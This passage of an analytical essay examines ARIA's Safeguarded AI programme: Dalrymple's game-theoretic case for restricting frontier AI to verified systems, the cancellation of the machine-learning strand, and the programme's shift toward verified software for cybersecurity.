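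### Why a small share of AI's value might be enough

Dalrymple hoped to build a scientific consensus on three points. First, developers could restrict their use of frontier AI to systems with quantitative guarantees. Second, such systems could eventually protect humanity from rogue AI, after which it would be safe to use superhuman AI freely. Third, reaching that stage would take less than 15 years, and the restricted systems would deliver more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI in the meantime. If the major players accepted these points, he argued, agreeing to hold back could be in each one's interest.

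The argument rests on a simple game in an appendix to the original thesis. Two players each choose safe or mainstream AI and race to build it. Dalrymple gives an accident a value of 0, and winning the race with mainstream AI and no accident a value of 1. His main assumptions are:

- Mainstream AI has a 50% chance of causing an accident, and safe AI a 0.6% chance.
- A player who chooses safe against a mainstream rival wins the race only 5% of the time.
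- A player who loses to mainstream AI keeps a tenth of the winner's value, while one who loses to safe AI keeps 99%, because the winner shares.

For a successful programme, these assumptions give a player the following expected payoffs:

| Player's own choice | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

A player who chooses mainstream against a safe rival wins 95% of the time and avoids an accident in half of those cases, which contributes 0.475. In the other 5%, the rival wins and shares, which adds about 0.03 and brings the total to 0.51.

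If both players choose safe, neither can gain by switching alone, since the player who switched would see their payoff drop from 0.66 to 0.51. This makes the pair of choices a Nash equilibrium. Both choosing mainstream is also a Nash equilibrium, since a player who switched to safe would drop from 0.28 to 0.08.

A game with this pattern is called a stag hunt. In the version in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, both players get 3 if they cooperate. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 2. If neither cooperates, each gets 1. In the usual story, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who expects the other to go for the stag should do the same.

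*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates the prisoner's dilemma with two countries deciding whether to build nuclear weapons. Building costs 1, and a country that builds alone can take 2 from its opponent. Building therefore gains a country 1 if its opponent doesn't build, and cuts its loss from 2 to 1 if its opponent does. So each country builds even if it trusts the other not to, and both end up worse off than if neither had built.

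In a deadlock, the players don't even want an agreement, because both would rather see everyone choose mainstream AI than everyone choose safe.

Which of these games the players are in depends on how much of AI's long-run value the safe path preserves. Dalrymple assumes that the restriction lasts T years, after which the full value becomes available. If L is the share of long-run value preserved, w is the share available during the wait, and d is the value today of £1 a year from now, then

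L = dᵀ + w × (1 − dᵀ)

The first term is the value of everything after the wait, and the second is what safe AI earns during it. Dalrymple took d to be 1/1.0533, from an American interest rate of 5.33%. For a successful programme he assumed a wait of 10 years and a w of 16.9%. Then d¹⁰ is 0.595, and L is 0.595 + 0.169 × 0.405, or about 66%. (Elsewhere the thesis puts w at 16.6% or 20%, which makes hardly any difference.)

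With his other assumptions unchanged, the game is a stag hunt if L is above about 51%, a prisoner's dilemma between 28% and 51%, and a deadlock below that. The formula then gives:

| Wait | w = 0% | w = 5% | w = 20% | w = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 59%, stag hunt | 62%, stag hunt | 68%, stag hunt | 80%, stag hunt |
| 15 years | 46%, prisoner's dilemma | 49%, prisoner's dilemma | 57%, stag hunt | 73%, stag hunt |
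| 20 years | 35%, prisoner's dilemma | 39%, prisoner's dilemma | 48%, prisoner's dilemma | 68%, stag hunt |
| 30 years | 21%, deadlock | 25%, deadlock | 37%, prisoner's dilemma | 61%, stag hunt |

If the wait is 10 years, cooperation would be rational even if verified AI earned nothing. The length of the wait matters much more than earnings. At a w of 16.9%, doubling the wait to 20 years cuts L from 66% to 46%, which turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Commercial success makes a big difference only if the wait is long.

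Dalrymple's headline targets, a 15-year wait with 5% of the value, leave the players just inside the prisoner's dilemma in his own model. To escape it, they would need nearly 9% of the value, or a wait of 14 years with 5%.

The programme's immediate aim was to change people's estimates of these two numbers. Dalrymple put the prevailing view at 30 years and 3%, which is a deadlock. He expected a successful programme to shift it to 13 years and 6%, which is a stag hunt. Nearly all of that change comes from the shorter wait. If only the value rose to 6%, L would be 26% and the deadlock would remain. If only the wait fell to 13 years, L would be 52%, just enough for a stag hunt.

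A successful demonstration of a verified grid controller would be good evidence that verified AI can earn money, but much weaker evidence about how soon verified systems could defend the world against rogue AI, which is a far more open-ended job than balancing a grid. A sceptic who thinks that defence is 30 years away could still think so after the demonstration succeeded.

Still, the plan avoided some of the difficulties that face a niche company, which needs higher sales, better techniques and new staff to raise a, the gain to verified systems, by more than g, the improvement in rival systems. Dalrymple wanted to lower g by having rivals agree to improve more slowly. Verified AI could then become competitive even if its alignment tax stayed high, because everyone would have accepted the same restriction.

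### What would hold an agreement together

In the game, the 95% tax is temporary, which partly explains why anyone would accept it without enforcement. Earning only 5% of AI's value for 10 years forfeits about 38% of its long-run value at Dalrymple's interest rate, which is less than the expected loss from a 50% chance of an accident.

Players in a stag hunt need to trust each other to cooperate, but they don't need a threat of punishment. With the payoffs above, a player who chooses safe gains 0.15 if the rival does the same and loses about 0.2 if the rival doesn't, so safe is the better choice if the player is at least 57% sure that the rival will choose it too.

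That threshold gets harder to meet with more players. Suppose one defector does as much damage as in the two-player game, and each rival has an independent 90% chance of keeping its word. With five rivals, the chance that all of them keep it is 59%, which is barely enough. With six it is 53%, and choosing safe is no longer the better option.

Dalrymple wanted the open tools to help create the necessary trust. Countries could use a shared checker to verify certificates from each other's AI systems and confirm that those systems followed internationally agreed rules. This was one of his reasons for making the tools free of restrictive patents.

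A certificate that a particular system follows the rules doesn't rule out its owner having another system elsewhere. Finding a hidden system would take inspections or some way to track computing hardware, which a proof checker doesn't provide. Ammann points out in the programme's second thesis that even for a declared system, an outsider needs good reason to believe that the proof is about that system.

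The conclusion also depends heavily on the 50% chance of an accident, which Dalrymple chose because he considered it the least confident estimate. If a player puts the chance at 20%, building mainstream AI against a safe rival is worth 0.79, compared with 0.66 for cooperating, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At Dalrymple's interest rate, the game is a stag hunt only if players believe the risk is above about 34%. The threshold is lower for more patient players, falling to about 9% if they discount the future by 1% a year. Governments might be that patient, but companies that report quarterly profits probably aren't.

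Sharing the benefits is just as important. If the loser of a race between two safe players kept only a tenth of the value, the payoff from cooperating would fall from 0.66 to 0.36, below the 0.48 from defecting. An agreement to build verified AI would therefore also have to settle who gets the benefits, and success in grid control would not help settle that.

The theory still has value because it explains how verified AI could matter without matching frontier systems, which most versions of the niche hypothesis don't. But the model relies far more on beliefs about danger, deadlines and sharing than on the commercial value of a narrow application.

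### Why ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand

At first, ARIA followed the plan more or less as written. In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine research teams would work on applications, two of them led by Oxford researchers. That June, ARIA advertised £18m for a single team to lead the Machine Learning strand, according to DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025).

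ARIA stopped the competition shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple said every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He had told colleagues that they would more likely than not select no team. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they shouldn't stop, and the chief executive soon agreed that they should.

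Dalrymple thought a dedicated ARIA-funded team was worth much less than when the programme began, because he now expected frontier firms to soon sell many of the capabilities the team was meant to develop. He didn't say that good applicants were scarce.

The contract was worth £18m, or about $23m at $1.30 to the pound. Anthropic spent that much on computing in little more than five hours of the third quarter of 2026. A small team can still make discoveries that a large company misses, but it can't expect to stay ahead on anything the company is also trying to improve.

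The cancelled team would have had four jobs. Some of them have since gone better without it than others:

- **Helping experts write world models and specifications.** General-purpose models can draft these, but the specifications in Ma and colleagues' tests often missed required behaviour.
- **Reasoning consistently about a world model.** Frontier models have improved at long chains of reasoning, but a correct mathematical argument doesn't establish that a model's estimates of probability in a power grid agree with one another.
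- **Establishing that an action or plan is safe.** Here Dalrymple's prediction looks best, at least for proofs about software, given how well EasyProver did with an ordinary frontier model.
- **Training controllers that are easy to verify, with a backup for emergencies.** Frontier firms have little commercial reason to do this, and the learned controllers that researchers have managed to verify are mostly tiny.

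So the cancellation was probably a good decision for proof-writing but a riskier one for controllers. The cancelled strand would have produced the verified controller for ARIA's original demonstration, and a better chatbot won't automatically replace that work.

### From power grids to cybersecurity

ARIA changed the Applications strand next. According to its programme page, it dropped a planned second phase for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls a physical process. The existing teams would finish their projects, and a few that had made exceptional progress might get extensions.

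The original applications were meant to demonstrate a safer way to deploy powerful AI than a general chat interface. This plan was based on the assumption that companies might not make AI with dangerous uses openly available. ARIA now says that rapid progress in frontier AI has proved this assumption wrong. It also wants to concentrate on cybersecurity because the need there is urgent.

Dalrymple became the programme's technical adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director. In her May 2026 thesis, Ammann confirms that the £18m moved to the tools, which ARIA wants to make useful for software, hardware and scientific models as well as controllers. She also thinks an international consensus on Dalrymple's approach is now less likely to form in time. The programme will instead try to make society more resilient by making important systems harder to attack.

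This removes the step that would have turned success in a narrow domain into a restriction on everyone. Ammann still hopes that working examples will change what engineers and regulators believe is possible, but her thesis includes nothing equivalent to the game model. Verified software can protect a power station from an AI-assisted attack whether or not the frontier firms agree to anything.

ARIA's funding call for the programme, published the same month, explains why software is the first target. An attacker who works purely through computer networks succeeds by making code do something its designers didn't intend. If engineers specify everything the code may do and prove that it does nothing else, the attacker has no such opening. The call excludes phishing, faulty configuration and physical attacks from this claim.

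The threat is growing quickly. The call cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity. It also cites DARPA's helicopter tests as evidence that verified software can withstand a determined attack.

The call estimates that a robust defence would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year worldwide. That figure deserves caution because it comes from what the call describes as a naive projection of an older estimate of the cost of cybercrime. It also measures the value to the public, and the seller of a verified component would never collect most of that.

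Teams work in eight-week cycles. They spend six weeks building and verifying a component, then a separate team of professional attackers spends a week trying to break it. The attackers can watch the whole development process and must document any successful attack. In the last week, the builders study the report and choose a new target, which can be more ambitious if AI tools have improved. This is a much better way to find a missing requirement than asking the people who wrote the specification to recheck it.

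The schedule allows about eight cycles from September 2026 to November 2027. Under the call, each team is expected to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing, or £1.6m in all, out of a budget of £2.5m to £3.5m. Around half the money could therefore go on computing, presumably much of it on the use of frontier models.

### What the programme had produced by late 2026

The cybersecurity awards were larger than ARIA had planned. The call offered £20m, and ARIA expected to fund three to six building teams and one team of attackers. By November 2026, ARIA's programme page listed eight projects with £22m in total. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices.

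ARIA's page gave no results for these projects. A team that started on 1 September would have finished its first cycle in late October, so there had been little time to produce any.

The tools have been in development for longer. A call in early 2025 offered £14.2m to teams of software developers, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. ARIA's *Funded projects* also lists theoretical work at more than a dozen institutions, some of it already finished. One active project, led by Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham, extends supermartingale certificates to a wider range of requirements. Giacobbe helped develop neural Lyapunov functions and neural model checking, so the programme still funds mathematics that could one day be used to verify a controller.

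Much of this mathematics is too abstract for a grid operator to use directly. Its value will depend on whether the software teams can turn it into something useful to engineers and AI agents before the programme ends in late 2027.

### What the change says about transfer

ARIA planned to use frontier models from the start, but assumed a specialist team would have to adapt them for verification. Within two years, its director expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the necessary skills without that team. The director's forecast agrees with the evidence from medical models, where improvements in the general model keep reaching the specialised version. But it is only one person's forecast, and nobody has measured how much a dedicated team would have added.

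The change also made the programme's results more useful to rivals. ARIA moved £18m from a strand whose techniques would have been secret to a set of tools that anyone can use. In his interview with ARIA, Dalrymple said frontier firms were eager for difficult new tasks to train their models on, and he offered them the open-source tools for this purpose. He called the arrangement a win-win because models better at proofs will make the tools more valuable.

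He may well be right about safety. If frontier models learn to write code together with its proof, people with no connection to ARIA could get more secure software. But, as with any open tool, an independent company that hoped to compete with those models through its proofs would gain no advantage over them.

ARIA abandoned its test of verified controllers because of developments in frontier AI, before the test could produce a result. The decision is therefore not evidence that the controllers failed in the market. Nobody trained the controller that was supposed to outperform uncertified rivals, the programme never offered one to a utility, and no government saw the demonstration that was supposed to change its mind.

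ARIA also had different incentives from a company. It had to choose the work that would do the most good with public money by the end of 2027, and a sudden rise in AI-assisted hacking was a strong reason to switch. Improvements in chatbots' programming ability would not have given a firm a reason to drop a signed contract to control a grid.

One of the original application teams may still provide evidence about demand. The chief executive and chief technology officer of HASH, a startup, lead a project on pharmaceutical supply chains. Their team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library and mathematical models of supply chain processes, and is now working with industrial partners. If a drug maker pays for a planning tool because its recommendations come with a guarantee, that will be the programme's first sign that a proof can attract a commercial customer. HASH would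 then have to find out whether other customers also want the guarantee or only want medicines delivered on time.
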